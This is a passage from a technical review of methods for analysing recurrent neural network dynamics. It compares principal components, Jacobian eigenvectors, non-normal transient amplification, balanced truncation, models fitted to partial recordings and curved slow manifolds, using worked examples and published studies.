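| At least 224 largest weight components | Needed for more than 99% of rewards at the speeds used in training |

PC6 accounted for 4.1% of the variance, but fixing it at zero reduced performance on uncued trials by 93%. Activity stayed close to its usual path and firing rates stayed within their usual range, so the drop did not come from pushing the network into unfamiliar states. Fixing the higher-numbered PCs at zero barely affected how well the top PCs encoded location, so PC6 presumably helps turn the location estimate into a decision to stop. PC3 mattered only when speeds differed from those in training, so it would have seemed unnecessary in a test at familiar speeds.

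Hawes and Nolan also tested what the smaller weight components do. When they changed the agent's speed for a single step, the location estimate was wrong immediately afterwards, and the network corrected it on the next step. If they reduced the weights to the two largest components before that next step, the error remained. Full correction required more than 224 components. Each of the smaller components only weakly influenced the two that track location, but removing the smaller components' combined input quickly reduced rewards on uncued trials to zero.

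A second task, in which the agent moves through a maze, gave similar results. The top two PCs held 66% of the variance and encoded location. With 64 weight components, the agent collected as many rewards as before, but it took less efficient routes and estimated its location less accurately. The number of rewards is therefore not enough to judge whether 64 components suffice.

Corrections like these are a plausible reason for a network to use directions of low variance, because a correction only has to be as large as the error. A network can need these directions to integrate accurately even if the total it stores lies along PC1 and PC2.

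### The search for a low-variance line attractor

None of these networks is a trained integrator whose slow eigenvector holds only a small share of the variance, which is the case that would separate PCA from the Jacobian most clearly. This share is easy to compute as the variance along the eigenvector divided by the total variance, but there appears to be no published trained integrator in which researchers measured it and found it small. The argument for this case rests on the derivation for linear networks, where a weakly driven slow mode can have an arbitrarily small share, and on evidence from related systems.

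*A Simple Reservoir Model of Working Memory with Real Values* (2018) describes the closest example, a network with random recurrent weights that stores a number. PC1 held more than 89% of the variance, but neither PC1 nor PC2 encoded the stored number directly. The number affected only the slope of the state's path in the plane of these two components. The components that correlated best with the number explained little of the variance. However, the paper identified them by correlation, not from the Jacobian, and training did not shape the recurrent weights.

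Recordings from prefrontal cortex provide similar evidence. *The geometry of cognition* (2026) reports that the leading PC during a memory delay mostly reflects the passage of time, which is the same in all conditions, while the remembered stimulus occupies a separate, stable subspace. In the prefrontal recordings that Soldado-Magraner and colleagues modelled, the dimension capturing late choice-related activity lay along the slowest modes and was one of several that each explained between 1% and 9% of the variance. They call these shares substantial, which is reasonable because their best models captured only 27% of the variance in these noisy responses.

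In other systems, the computation lies in directions of high variance. In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, a model fitted to recordings from mice has one slow integrating dimension, which contributes more than any other to PC1. The line attractor in the sentiment networks also dominates the variance. *Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior* (2026) compares ways of choosing a plane in a trained network with 64 units, using the state just before a cue to predict the strength of the response. A plane chosen from the network's dynamics scored 0.268 and the top two PCs 0.254, a negligible difference. The paper attributes this to the simple task, which leaves the trained network with few dimensions to choose from, so different methods find the same plane.

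Theory suggests that agreement between the slow mode and PC1 is common but not inevitable. When linear networks learn to integrate, those that start from small weights have a slow mode that is also PC1, whereas those that start from large weights mix many modes. Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, connect the first outcome to the aligned regime and the second to the oblique one. But the second outcome isn't an example of a single slow direction with little variance, because it involves many modes.

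Noise gives another reason to expect a line attractor to be long. Suppose the output has to range from −1 to 1, and the network's position along the line ranges from −L to L. By the equation for z, larger readout weights allow a smaller L. But if internal noise moves the state along the line by about 0.01 at each step, these random movements add up to about 0.1 after 100 steps. That error is 10% of the largest stored value if L = 1, and 100% if L = 0.1. The network can't damp this noise the way an oblique network damps noise in its output, because feedback that returns the state to the middle of the line would also erase the stored total.

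This argument gives a lower bound on the variance of a memory but no upper bound on the variance of other activity. A memory is therefore most likely to account for a small share of the variance in a network with strong activity unrelated to the stored quantity, such as a response to the passage of time or a second task. Adding an irrelevant input may not be enough, because training may shrink its input weights. An experimenter could prevent this by fixing those weights, or by requiring the network to report the second input immediately without storing it. Comparing networks with progressively stronger second inputs would then show whether PC1 stops aligning with the line attractor while the slow eigenvalue stays close to one.

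Such an experiment should measure the whole slow subspace, not only its slowest direction. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, plain networks trained on context-dependent integration integrated with a single linear mode, while gated networks used several. A small share along one eigenvector of a gated network could therefore mean only that the rest of the memory lies along the other slow eigenvectors.

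## Transient amplification and what eigenvectors miss

A line attractor with little variance would still show up in the Jacobian's eigenvalues. But some networks store or amplify information without any slow mode. All their eigenvalues have magnitudes well below one, yet a small disturbance can grow several-fold before it disappears. In a linear network, this requires a non-normal Jacobian, which is one without a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors.

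### Eigenvalues and singular values

Take two units with the Jacobian

J = [[0.5, 5], [0, 0.4]]

The eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.4, with time constants of 1.4 and 1.1 steps, so a ranking by time constant suggests that any disturbance decays almost at once. But a disturbance of (0, 1), which changes only the second unit, moves the state to (5, 0.4), then to (4.5, 0.16) and (3.05, 0.064). The state takes six steps to get closer to the fixed point than it was at the start.

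The growth comes from cancellation. The right eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (−50, 1), which lie along lines about one degree apart, and the disturbance is the sum of 50 times the first and one times the second:

(0, 1) = 50·(1, 0) + (−50, 1)

In the first coordinate, the two modes contribute 50 and −50, which cancel. One step later the contributions are 25 and −20, which sum to 5. Each mode decays at the rate set by its eigenvalue, but the rates differ, so the contributions no longer cancel.

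Singular values measure this growth directly. The largest singular value of J, here 5.04, is the greatest factor by which one step can lengthen a displacement. The direction that grows most is (0.10, 0.995), close to the second unit's axis. For k steps, the greatest factor is the largest singular value of Jᵏ, which is 4.51 for two steps, 3.05 for three and 0.58 for six. Eigenvalues determine how fast this factor falls in the long run.

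If J is normal, its singular values are the absolute values of its eigenvalues, so a stable normal network can't lengthen any displacement, even for one step. A largest singular value well above the largest |λ| is therefore a sign of non-normality.

### A hidden feedforward chain

Nearly parallel eigenvectors are awkward coordinates, since small states turn into large numbers that cancel. The Schur form keeps the coordinates perpendicular. It writes

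J = OTOᵀ

where the columns of O are perpendicular unit vectors and T is upper triangular, with the eigenvalues on its diagonal. (Complex eigenvalues need either complex vectors or two-by-two blocks on the diagonal.) An entry above the diagonal is the weight with which activity along one Schur vector feeds into an earlier one. If J is normal, there are no such entries and each vector affects only itself. Otherwise activity can pass along the vectors in one direction, as in a feedforward chain.

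The example is already triangular, so its chain is plain to see: the second unit drives the first with weight 5 and gets nothing back. In most networks the chain runs between patterns of activity instead of single units. Rotating the example by 45° gives

J′ = [[2.95, −2.45], [2.55, −2.05]]

This matrix has the same eigenvalues and singular values, but now the first unit excites both units and the second inhibits both. If the first unit's activity rises by 0.1 and the second's falls by 0.1, one step later both are up by about 0.5. The difference between the two units' activities drives their sum with weight 5, but the sum does not drive the difference.

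Murphy and Miller named this mechanism balanced amplification. *Active filtering*, a review of sensory cortex, stresses that the responses the mechanism produces start quickly and fade quickly once the input stops, as cortical responses do. Amplification by a slow mode would take longer to build up and to fade. Balanced amplification should be common in brains, because each neuron either excites or inhibits its targets (Dale's law), which makes linearized cortical dynamics non-normal.

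A chain can also store information without amplifying it. Suppose each of 100 units copies the activity of the unit before it, and the input enters the first unit. A readout that sums all the units then gives the exact sum of the last 100 inputs, so the network is a perfect integrator for any task of fewer than 100 steps. An analyst who looks for slow modes will find none, because all the eigenvalues are zero, which corresponds to a time constant of zero. The only right eigenvector points along the last unit, which holds each input just before it is lost.

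One summary of non-normality is the size of the part of T above the diagonal divided by the size of J, where size is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This ratio is 0 for a normal matrix and 0.99 for the two-unit example. It doesn't measure how the connections are arranged, which also affects amplification. Some simulations in *Regimes and mechanisms of transient amplification in abstract and biological neural networks* take the feedforward part from a circuit whose structure is finely tuned to amplify, while others draw it at random. The analyst also chooses the order of the eigenvalues on the diagonal, and a different order gives different Schur vectors, so a vector's exact position in the chain isn't very meaningful.

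### Two misleading models with one dimension

When white noise of equal variance drives both units in the two-unit example, the first unit holds 98% of the total variance, and PC1 lies 2.8° from that unit's axis. The slow right eigenvector lies exactly along the axis, so PCA and the Jacobian give almost the same direction to keep. Both leave out the second unit, although noise entering there causes 98% of the variance in the first.

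The slow-mode model keeps only the mode with eigenvalue 0.5. With the eigenvector projection, the disturbance (0, 1) enters the model with size 50, because the left eigenvector is (1, 50). The model is accurate in the long run but overestimates the early response, because it omits the second mode, which cancels most of that 50 early on. After ten steps the model's response is still 12% too high, by which time the true response has fallen below 0.05. With the perpendicular projection, the disturbance does not enter the model.

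The one-PC model follows z(t+1) = 0.75·z(t) plus noise, whether the analyst projects J onto PC1 or fits the model to the recorded activity by least squares. Its time constant is 3.4 steps, more than twice that of either real mode. It also hardly responds to the disturbance, which is almost perpendicular to PC1.

| Model | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 5 | Sum over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
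| Full network | 0 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.05 | 1.05 | 16.7 |
| Slow mode, eigenvector projection | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 1.56 | 100 |
| Slow mode, perpendicular projection | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PC1 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Balanced truncation, one dimension | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 18.4 |

The table gives the first unit's response to the disturbance (0, 1). The method used for the last row accounts for the second unit's effect on the first.

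### Balanced truncation

Control engineers often have to replace a large linear system with a small one that responds to inputs in nearly the same way. *Principal component analysis in linear systems* (Moore, 1981) introduced the standard solution, balanced truncation. Moore applied PCA to a system's responses to injected signals to study both how inputs affect the state and how the state affects the output.

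For a network with input matrix B and readout C, the method uses two matrices, called Gramians:

W_c = BBᵀ + J BBᵀ Jᵀ + J² BBᵀ (Jᵀ)² + …

W_o = CᵀC + Jᵀ CᵀC J + (Jᵀ)² CᵀC J² + …

The controllability Gramian W_c measures how strongly inputs excite each direction. The observability Gramian W_o measures how strongly each direction affects present and future output. If the network starts at state a and receives no input, aᵀW_o a is the sum of its squared outputs from that step on.

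The series for W_c is the same as the series for the stationary covariance Σ, with BBᵀ in place of the noise covariance Q. PCA on a long recording of a network with white-noise input therefore ranks directions by W_c alone. Kumar, Frank and Bouchard (2024) note in *Identifying Feedforward and Feedback Controllable Subspaces of Neural Population Dynamics* that control theorists have long known this, and trace the result to Moore. Ranking by time constant uses neither Gramian, because it ignores both the inputs and the readout.

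In the two-unit example, with equal inputs to both units and the whole state as output, the two Gramians rank the units in opposite orders:

| | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Excitation by inputs (diagonal of W_c) | 60.9 | 1.2 |
| Effect on present and future states (diagonal of W_o) | 1.3 | 60.7 |

Balanced truncation uses coordinates in which W_c and W_o are the same diagonal matrix. Its diagonal entries are the Hankel singular values, the square roots of the eigenvalues of W_cW_o. A direction gets a high value only if inputs excite it and it affects the output. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, describe these values as invariant. Recording one unit on a scale ten times larger changes W_c and W_o in opposite ways, so the Hankel singular values stay the same. The Jacobian's eigenvalues also stay the same, but PCA variances change.

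In the example, the values are 12.3 and 5.2. The second is 42% of the first, a sign that one dimension is not enough, even though one principal component retains 98% of the variance. If an analyst keeps only one dimension, the balanced model reproduces the summed response to within about 10%. It can't reproduce the delay, because a single dimension can't represent a signal that first has to pass from one unit to another.

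W_c and W_o are identical if J is symmetric, all inputs are equally strong, and the output is the whole state. The PCs, the eigenvectors and the balanced directions then coincide, so the method matters most for non-normal networks and for networks with selective inputs or readouts.

Balanced truncation also has limits. A perfect line attractor has no stationary Gramians, just as it has no stationary variance, so the analyst has to sum over the length of a trial instead. The result also depends on the choice of output. If C is the trained readout, a direction that directly affects only other hidden units counts as observable only when its effect reaches the readout. An analyst of a trained network probably wants this, but someone interested in internal representations might choose the whole state as the output.

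### Nonlinear systems and neural networks

A linearization can miss the important direction even when its Jacobian is perfectly normal. Otto and colleagues give an example with three variables:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 20x₁x₃

dx₂/dt = −2x₂ + 20x₂x₃

dx₃/dt = −5x₃

(The paper also adds an input to each equation.) At the origin the Jacobian is diagonal and x₃ decays fastest, so a ranking by time constant drops it. PCA also drops it because its variance is small. But x₃ multiplies the other two variables. Starting from (1, 1, 1), x₁ grows to about 25 before it decays, whereas x₁ would never grow if x₃ started at zero.

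Their method replaces the two Gramians with averages over real trajectories. The covariance of the states replaces W_c, and the covariance of the gradients of future outputs with respect to the current state replaces W_o. Backpropagation in a recurrent network computes these gradients by running the linearized equations backwards along a trajectory, so anyone who can train such a network can also compute them.

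They tested the method on a simulated jet of fluid, reducing its 100,000 state variables to 40. PCA reconstructed the recorded states best at nearly all times, but the model built on it missed the growth of disturbances. The model from ordinary balancing around the equilibrium captured the early growth but then diverged. The model from balancing with sampled gradients also captured the early growth and stayed physically plausible afterwards, although its forecasts were accurate only for a short time.

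Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to neural networks. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025) applies balanced truncation to state space models, whose layers contain linear recurrent systems, so the classical theory fits them directly. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) linearizes a network around one input and computes Hankel singular values for its hidden units. Its observability matrix is CᵀC, the first term of the series, so it measures only the immediate effect on the output. If only the first unit in the running example were read out, this matrix would miss the second unit's effect on the output through the first. *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability-Observability Tests* (2026) argues that a hidden direction is worth keeping only if the data reach it and it matters for the output. It also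 cautions that the theory needs adapting because deep networks are nonlinear and have no control signals in the classical sense.

Kumar and colleagues developed a related method for brain recordings, where neither the equations nor the inputs are available. It uses only correlations across time to look for the subspace from which a controller could most easily estimate and regulate the activity. They prove that, for symmetric dynamics and equal inputs, the method selects the slowest modes, as PCA does. In simulated networks of 200 neurons that obey Dale's law, the method's subspace and the PCA subspace moved apart almost steadily as non-normality increased.

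The subspaces were also far apart in real recordings. With two dimensions each, the average angle between them was 49° and 58° in two datasets from monkey motor cortex and more than 67° in rat hippocampus. The new subspace predicted behaviour better than the PCs did in every dataset, but this doesn't show that feedback control is the reason, because the new method also uses the order of the states, which PCA ignores. The method of Clark, Livezey and Bouchard, which uses the order without reference to control, would be a more informative baseline.

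### The Continuous Thought Machine

The Continuous Thought Machine is a recurrent network that processes a single image over a fixed number of internal steps, or ticks. At each tick it attends to part of the image's features and updates its neurons. It reads its prediction from a memory that accumulates products of pairs of neurons' activities. In *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, Hannagan (2026) analyzed the version trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. This version has 4,096 neurons and runs for 50 ticks.

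The memory changes at every tick, so the network as a whole has no fixed input to linearize around. Hannagan froze the image features, the accumulated memory and the recent history of each neuron's input, so that only the neurons' current activity could change. One tick then becomes a map from one state to the next, and repeating it led to a fixed point for 3,055 of 3,072 combinations of image and tick. For a subset of these combinations, Hannagan restarted the map 3,456 times from random states or states from other images, and every run reached the fixed point already found for that combination.

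At these fixed points, the median spectral radius (the largest |λ|) was 0.15, which corresponds to a time constant of about half a tick. The largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which a small disturbance can grow in one tick, had a median of 3.2 and a maximum of 74. Few directions grow like this, and a typical random direction shrinks to about 7% of its length in one tick, so testing stability with random disturbances would have missed the growth.

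The feedforward share of the Schur form was 0.99, as in the two-unit example, compared with 0.71 for a random Gaussian matrix of the same size. Part of this comes from the architecture, because a network with trained image processing but untrained recurrence already had a share of 0.93. But that network didn't lengthen any displacement, and training raised the typical ratio of the largest singular value to the spectral radius from about 7 to about 23. Smaller versions trained on handwritten digits and on small photographs were also non-normal, but most of their maps did not amplify. They differ from the ImageNet network in both size and task, so the comparison doesn't establish whether size or task causes the amplification.

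The state follows its moving fixed point one tick behind. Each tick removes almost 90% of the distance to the current fixed point, but it also updates the memory, which moves the fixed point about as far away again. On average, the state was 5.9 units from the previous tick's fixed point and 41.4 from the current one. Hannagan points out that most of this lag follows from the strong contraction, but the distance the fixed point moves at each tick does not.

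The network's designers had reported waves of activity that travel across its neurons. Ordering the neurons by when the moving fixed point peaks in each of them reproduced these waves. A feedforward chain also seems a natural explanation, but neurons further along the chain should then peak later. Hannagan found no such relation, with a rank correlation of −0.08 between a neuron's position in the chain and its peak time.

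The correlation alone is weak evidence, because a neuron's position in the chain depends on the arbitrary order of the eigenvalues. A better argument is that the chain changes with the Jacobian at every tick, so no single chain could organize a wave that lasts dozens of ticks. The chain also acts only on the gap between the state and its fixed point, while the wave is in the movement of the fixed point. The amplification's role in the network remains unknown.

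Neither of the usual subspaces would show much about how this network classifies images. Its Jacobian has no slow directions to keep, because anything that lasts longer than a tick is in the memory, which the analysis holds constant. The leading plane of the fixed points' path mostly shows movement that all images share. Differences between classes account for about 10% of the variance in the fixed points, and only 0.5% of that between-class variance lies in the plane. Yet a linear classifier given the fixed points could tell 50 classes apart with 82% accuracy from the first tick.

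### Jacobians of fitted models

Hannagan could compute the Jacobian from the network's equations. Neuroscientists usually have only a recording of some of the neurons, so they fit a model to the recording and analyze the model's Jacobian.

Suppose the network in the two-unit example receives equal white noise in both units, and a researcher records only the first. The least-squares fit is h₁(t+1) = 0.745·h₁(t), with a time constant of 3.4 steps, although the network's eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.4. The unrecorded second unit drives the first in the same direction for several steps, and the fitted model can represent that input only as persistence in the first unit. A longer recording would not correct the error, because the fitted coefficient converges to 0.745 as the amount of data grows.

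*Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) reports the same error in larger networks. The researchers simulated two networks of 500 neurons that add up an input over time. One has a line attractor, and the other is a feedforward chain hidden in distributed patterns of activity, whose connectivity matrix has only zero eigenvalues. The researchers recorded 5% of the neurons in each network and fitted a linear model with five hidden variables, a standard method for brain data.

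Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well, and both had one very slow mode. Researchers sometimes conclude that a model contains a line attractor if log₂(τ₁/τ₂) is above 1, where τ₁ and τ₂ are its longest and second-longest time constants. Both models scored above 6, so the slowest mode's time constant was more than 64 times the next longest, but for the chain this mode was an artefact of the fit.

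A model with five variables can represent only a few stages of a long chain, so it can produce a long memory only through an eigenvalue close to one. Qian and colleagues prove that for chains with white-noise input, the fitted model's largest eigenvalue approaches one and the others approach zero as the chain grows and the number of recorded neurons stays the same. In another kind of non-normal network, whose connectivity has only a few independent components, fits to 5% of the neurons showed a false line attractor when there were two components and a false plane attractor when there were three. Models fitted to partial recordings of nonlinear networks could also have stable fixed points and cycles that the real network lacks.

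The fits err only by finding a line attractor where there is none. If the real network is normal, the fitted time constants can't exceed its longest one. The fits also recovered a true line attractor from 5% of the network's neurons. A fitted model without slow modes is therefore fairly good evidence against a line attractor, but a model with one slow mode could come from a network with or without a line attractor. The hypothalamus study, which introduced the score, may well be right about the line attractor it reports in mice, but the fitted eigenvalues can't settle the question.

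Partial recording also distorts the non-normality measured in a fitted model, so measuring it doesn't solve the problem. Müller, Hennig and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Geometric Assumptions in Active Learning for Non-Normal Neural Dynamics*, simulated a three-stage chain within 100 neurons. Fitted models gave the right value for the chain's non-normality only when nearly all the neurons were recorded. Fits to fewer than about half of the neurons underestimated it, and fits to larger but still incomplete subsets overestimated it.

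The eigenvalues of a strongly non-normal matrix are also very sensitive to small errors. In the two-unit example, changing the weight from the first unit to the second from 0 to 0.06, about 1% of the largest weight, raises the larger eigenvalue from 0.5 to exactly 1, which gives the network a line attractor. In a normal matrix, a change of the same size would leave every eigenvalue within 0.06 of an original one. Anyone who reports a slow mode in a fitted model should therefore refit the model to different parts of the data and check how much the eigenvalue varies.

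Another useful check is to fit models with more hidden variables than the variance seems to require. Researchers often choose the smallest model that passes a variance threshold, and Qian and colleagues point out that this favours line attractors. Predicting several steps ahead can also expose the error. The one-unit fit predicts a correlation of 0.23 between activity now and activity five steps later, but the true value is 0.08.

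The same problem arises with trained networks, even though every unit is available. A researcher who reduces the activity to a few PCs and then fits a dynamical model to them loses the other directions, just as a partial recording does. The 0.75 from the one-PC model is the same kind of error as the 0.745 from the one-unit fit. It is safer to compute the Jacobian in the full state space first and reduce the dimension afterwards.

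For brains, Qian and colleagues recommend disturbing the activity directly. A displacement along a true line attractor stays where it is, whereas in a chain it moves from stage to stage and then vanishes, after a time that depends on where it began. The choice of disturbance affects how many are needed. In the strongly non-normal simulations of Müller and colleagues, stimulating along the estimated left eigenvectors, the directions whose effects grow most, took about 19 stimulations to match the accuracy of 1,000 random ones. When they made the simulated dynamics nonlinear, this method still beat random stimulation in the normal and mildly non-normal networks, but a method that spreads the stimulation evenly over perpendicular directions learned faster. In the most non-normal of the nonlinear networks, no linear model predicted the activity well, however they chose the stimulation.

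## Curved slow manifolds and the reach of a linear approximation

A Jacobian computed at one state describes a network accurately only near that state. A trained network's states range much further, and the surface they settle on is usually curved. An analyst can test how much this matters by replacing the network with its linearizations and comparing the two.

### Replacing a network with its linearizations

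Sussillo and Barak tried this with the network that outputs the average of the last two pulses. The full network processed each one-second pulse, and a set of linear maps replaced it for the next 20 seconds. At every time step, the program found the closest of 2,000 slow points and applied that point's linear map, including its small constant drift.

After a pulse, the network has to store the new value and move the previous one into the place for the older value. The mean squared difference between the linear maps and the network was 0.0067 for the new value and 0.074 for the older one, or typical errors of about 0.08 and 0.27 on values between −1 and 1. If the values were evenly spread, guessing zero every time would give a typical error of 0.58, so the linear maps approximated the network well for the new value but only roughly for the older one. The test was lenient, because the linear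 maps never had to process a pulse.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues linearized their review-reading LSTM at the fixed point nearest to each state and predicted the next state. The error was around 10% of the length of the state, not of the step. If a word typically moves the state by 10% of the state's length, predicting no movement would give the same error.

When Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran the linearized network over whole reviews without correcting it, errors accumulated and its accuracy was much worse than the LSTM's. A linear model trained directly on the task came within about 3% of the LSTM. A linear system can therefore do this task nearly as well, and they attribute the failure to errors in the approximation. Direct training adjusts a model's weights to give the right answer at the end of a review, whereas linearization matches the network only for one step near one point.

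Errors accumulate fastest in the direction that matters most for memory, because a line attractor stores errors just as it stores evidence. Suppose each step adds an error of 0.01 along a line attractor and the same error along a fast mode with λ = 0.5. After 175 steps, the error along the line is 1.75, while the error along the fast mode has levelled off at 0.02.

Choosing a subspace doesn't require this much accuracy. If an estimated slow eigenvector is 10° from the true one, it still captures 97% of the true one's squared length. But if the estimated eigenvalue is 0.99 instead of 1, a simulation retains only 17% of the first word's effect after 175 words. A linearization can therefore simulate the network poorly and still give the right directions to plot. A small one-step error also doesn't show that the directions are right. The restricted simulations described earlier test a subspace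 better because they keep the network's nonlinear update.

### What remains of a broken line attractor

As the two-unit running total showed, even a 1% change to the weights can destroy an exact line attractor. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* illustrates what remains afterwards with two units that inhibit each other. With w for the strength of the inhibition, their equations are

dh₁/dt = −h₁ + max(0, 1 − w·h₂)

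dh₂/dt = −h₂ + max(0, 1 − w·h₁)

If w = 1, every state between (1, 0) and (0, 1) with h₁ + h₂ = 1 is a fixed point. The eigenvalues are 0 along this line and −2 across it. Changing w by 1% leaves only isolated fixed points:

| w | Fixed points | Eigenvalue along the line | Eigenvalue across it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | One attractor near the middle | −0.01 | −1.99 |
| 1 | The whole line | 0 | −2 |
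| 1.01 | A saddle near the middle and an attractor at each end | 0.01 | −2.01 |

In the long run, the first network retains nothing, the second stores a continuous quantity and the third stores one bit. Over a short task they are hard to tell apart, because in all three the state collapses onto nearly the same line within a few time units. In the two altered networks, it then drifts along the line at no more than about 0.007 per time unit, so after ten time units the stored value has moved by at most 5% of the line's length.

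This behaviour is general. Fenichel's theorem on invariant manifolds applies to any bounded set of fixed points that attracts nearby states at a rate clearly above zero. If the equations are smooth and the change to them is small enough, a surface of the same shape remains close to the original. It still attracts nearby states, and states on it can leave only at an edge. The surface no longer consists of fixed points, but states move along it slowly, at a speed proportional to the size of the change.

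*Back to the Continuous Attractor* also derives a converse. If the fastest motion along such a surface has speed η, some change to the equations of size η or less would turn the surface into an exact continuous attractor. This speed also limits how much a network can forget during a task, because the average memory error after time t is at most t·η.

The researchers tested this on networks of 64, 128 and 256 units that had to remember an angle or update it by adding up velocities. The most common structure in the trained networks was a ring of alternating attractors and saddles. In the two examples with published spectra, the largest eigenvalue stayed close to zero along the ring, with a gap between it and the second. The memory error at the trained length of 256 steps stayed below the bound. Networks with similar errors at that length could have very different errors over longer times, because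 the state eventually reaches one of the attractors and the error then depends on how many there are.

The number of fixed points is therefore a poor description of such a memory, and the gap between the eigenvalues is a better one. A search that accepts only exact fixed points can also produce a subspace that is too small. If a ring has only one attractor and one saddle, on opposite sides, the slow eigenvectors at these two points are parallel, so an SVD of the two vectors gives a single direction, although the ring spans a plane. Slow points from all around the ring would give both dimensions.

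The networks were trained with noise added to the hidden state, which favours surfaces that attract nearby states, so the gap may be less reliable in networks trained without noise. The theory also excludes feedforward chains, which store information without a slow surface.

### Divisive normalization

Gu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, examined whether a network's design can make slow manifolds easier to learn. Divisive normalization is an operation found in many cortical circuits, in which the pooled activity of a group of neurons divides the input to each of them. In their network, each excitatory unit r has an inhibitory partner g:

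τᵣ dr/dt = −r + (A·φ(r) + I) / (η + g)

τ_g dg/dt = −g + W·φ(r)

Here φ is the activation function, I is the external input, and A and W hold positive weights. The constant η prevents division by zero. When overall activity rises, g also rises and weakens the effect of every input.

About 90% of these networks formed a reliable ring, compared with fewer than half of the GRUs and LSTMs. When the task only required remembering an angle, the absolute values of the eigenvalues clustered near 0 and near 1 with nothing in between, so the number of slow directions was clear. When the network had to update the angle from a velocity input, intermediate eigenvalues partly filled the gap. Gu and colleagues attribute these eigenvalues to modes that process the velocity before it reaches the ring. If so, keeping only the slowest modes would show the stored angle but not how the input changes it, just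 as it would leave out the modes for "not" in the review networks.

The recurrent weights were also lower-dimensional. With 256 units, 35 to 38 dimensions accounted for 99% of the weights' squared Frobenius norm, whereas the GRUs and LSTMs needed at least 240. The dimensionality of the weights doesn't determine how many PCs are needed to describe the activity.

Gu and colleagues describe division as essential for keeping the ring intact under changing input, but their own control suggests that it matters less in practice. Networks that subtracted the inhibition instead of dividing by it formed equally good rings in the memory task. In the velocity task, their rings broke up into more isolated attractors, but the networks still performed competitively. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* argues that isolated attractors do little harm as long as the motion between them is slow compared with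 the task. They can even help over much longer delays, because noise makes the stored angle wander along a flat ring, while an attractor holds it in place.

### Spectral submanifolds

If the surface is curved, an analyst can fit the surface itself instead of a flat subspace. Marraffa and colleagues do this in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* with spectral submanifolds, a tool from mechanical engineering. A spectral submanifold passes through a fixed point and is tangent there to a chosen set of the Jacobian's eigenvectors. A state that starts on the surface stays on it. Many surfaces can meet these conditions, and the spectral submanifold is the smoothest.

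A system with two variables shows the calculation:

dh₁/dt = −0.03·h₁

dh₂/dt = −h₂ + h₁²

At the origin, the Jacobian has eigenvalues −0.03 and −1, and the slow eigenvector is (1, 0). The slow subspace is therefore the h₁ axis, but the term h₁² pushes h₂ up, so trajectories settle onto a curve instead. We can find this curve by substituting h₂ = c·h₁². Along it, h₂ changes at the rate 2c·h₁·(−0.03·h₁) = −0.06c·h₁², while the second equation gives (1 − c)·h₁². The two rates are equal if c = 1/0.94 ≈ 1.06. On the curve, the single equation dh₁/dt = −0.03·h₁ describes the motion, and h₂ can be computed from h₁.

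In the same calculation, the method would fail if h₁ decayed at a rate of 0.5, because the two sides would be −c and 1 − c, which can't be equal. The theory therefore requires that no fast eigenvalue equal certain whole-number combinations of slow ones, such as twice a slow eigenvalue. Exact matches are unlikely in a trained network.

PCA handles this curve badly. If h₁ is evenly spread between −1 and 1, PC1 is the h₁ axis and explains 77% of the variance, so a one-dimensional system appears to need two components. If h₁ ranges from −2 to 2, the bend is large enough to make PC1 the h₂ axis. Projecting onto PC1 then gives h₁ = 1 and h₁ = −1 the same value, because both have the same h₂. Projecting onto the slow eigenvector at the origin still gives the correct position along the curve but puts every state at h₂ = 0.

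For a network with many units, a program called SSMLearn fits the surface to simulated trajectories. If y is the displacement from the fixed point and the columns of V span the chosen eigenvectors, the surface has the form

y = V·η + H·m(η), with η = Vᵀy

where η is the position within the slow subspace, m(η) lists its squares, cubes and higher products, and H holds the fitted coefficients. The first term is the flat subspace, and the second bends it. The program then fits a polynomial equation for how η changes over time.

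### Three networks as curves and surfaces

Marraffa and colleagues applied the method to three trained networks. For the decision network, the table lists the periods with and without a stimulus separately. The first error is the mean distance of test trajectories from the surface, and the second measures how well the reduced equation reproduces them:

| Network | Modes used | Surface | Distance error | Trajectory error |
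|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision, 100 units, stimulus on | One unstable | Curve | 0.007 | 0.03 |
| Decision, 100 units, stimulus off | One slow and stable | Curve | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Sine waves, 100 units | One unstable complex pair | Two-dimensional | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Angle memory, 256 units | Two unstable | Two-dimensional | 0.01 | 0.1 |

In the sine-wave result, the reduced model oscillated at 1.92 Hz and the full network at 1.91 Hz, despite the large trajectory error in the last column. This small frequency difference makes the two oscillations drift out of phase, which could account for at least part of the error.

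The decision network performs the task of Mante and colleagues, who explained their network by two line attractors, one for each context. Marraffa and colleagues found that, with the stimulus off, the network has a true attractor near its starting state, with one slow mode. States collapse onto the curve tangent to that mode, then move slowly along it towards the attractor. In this reading, the slow points along Mante and colleagues' line attractor lie on this curve.

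A slow curve remains when a clear stimulus is on, but its fixed points are different. An unstable fixed point now separates two attractors, one for each choice. The relevant input shifts this boundary so that the starting state lies on the side of the correct choice.

The older description and the new one predict nearly the same activity for a trial of normal length, but they differ if the stimulus stops and the network keeps running. An exact line attractor would keep the accumulated evidence, whereas states on the curve near the middle attractor eventually return to it and the evidence is lost.

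The picture of two attractors and a boundary may not hold for weak stimuli. As the relevant input goes from −0.015 to 0.020, fixed points appear or vanish in pairs four times. The weakest inputs in the task, ±0.009, lie within that range. The slow curve persists throughout, but no single polynomial describes it for all inputs, because the fixed point it is attached to disappears.

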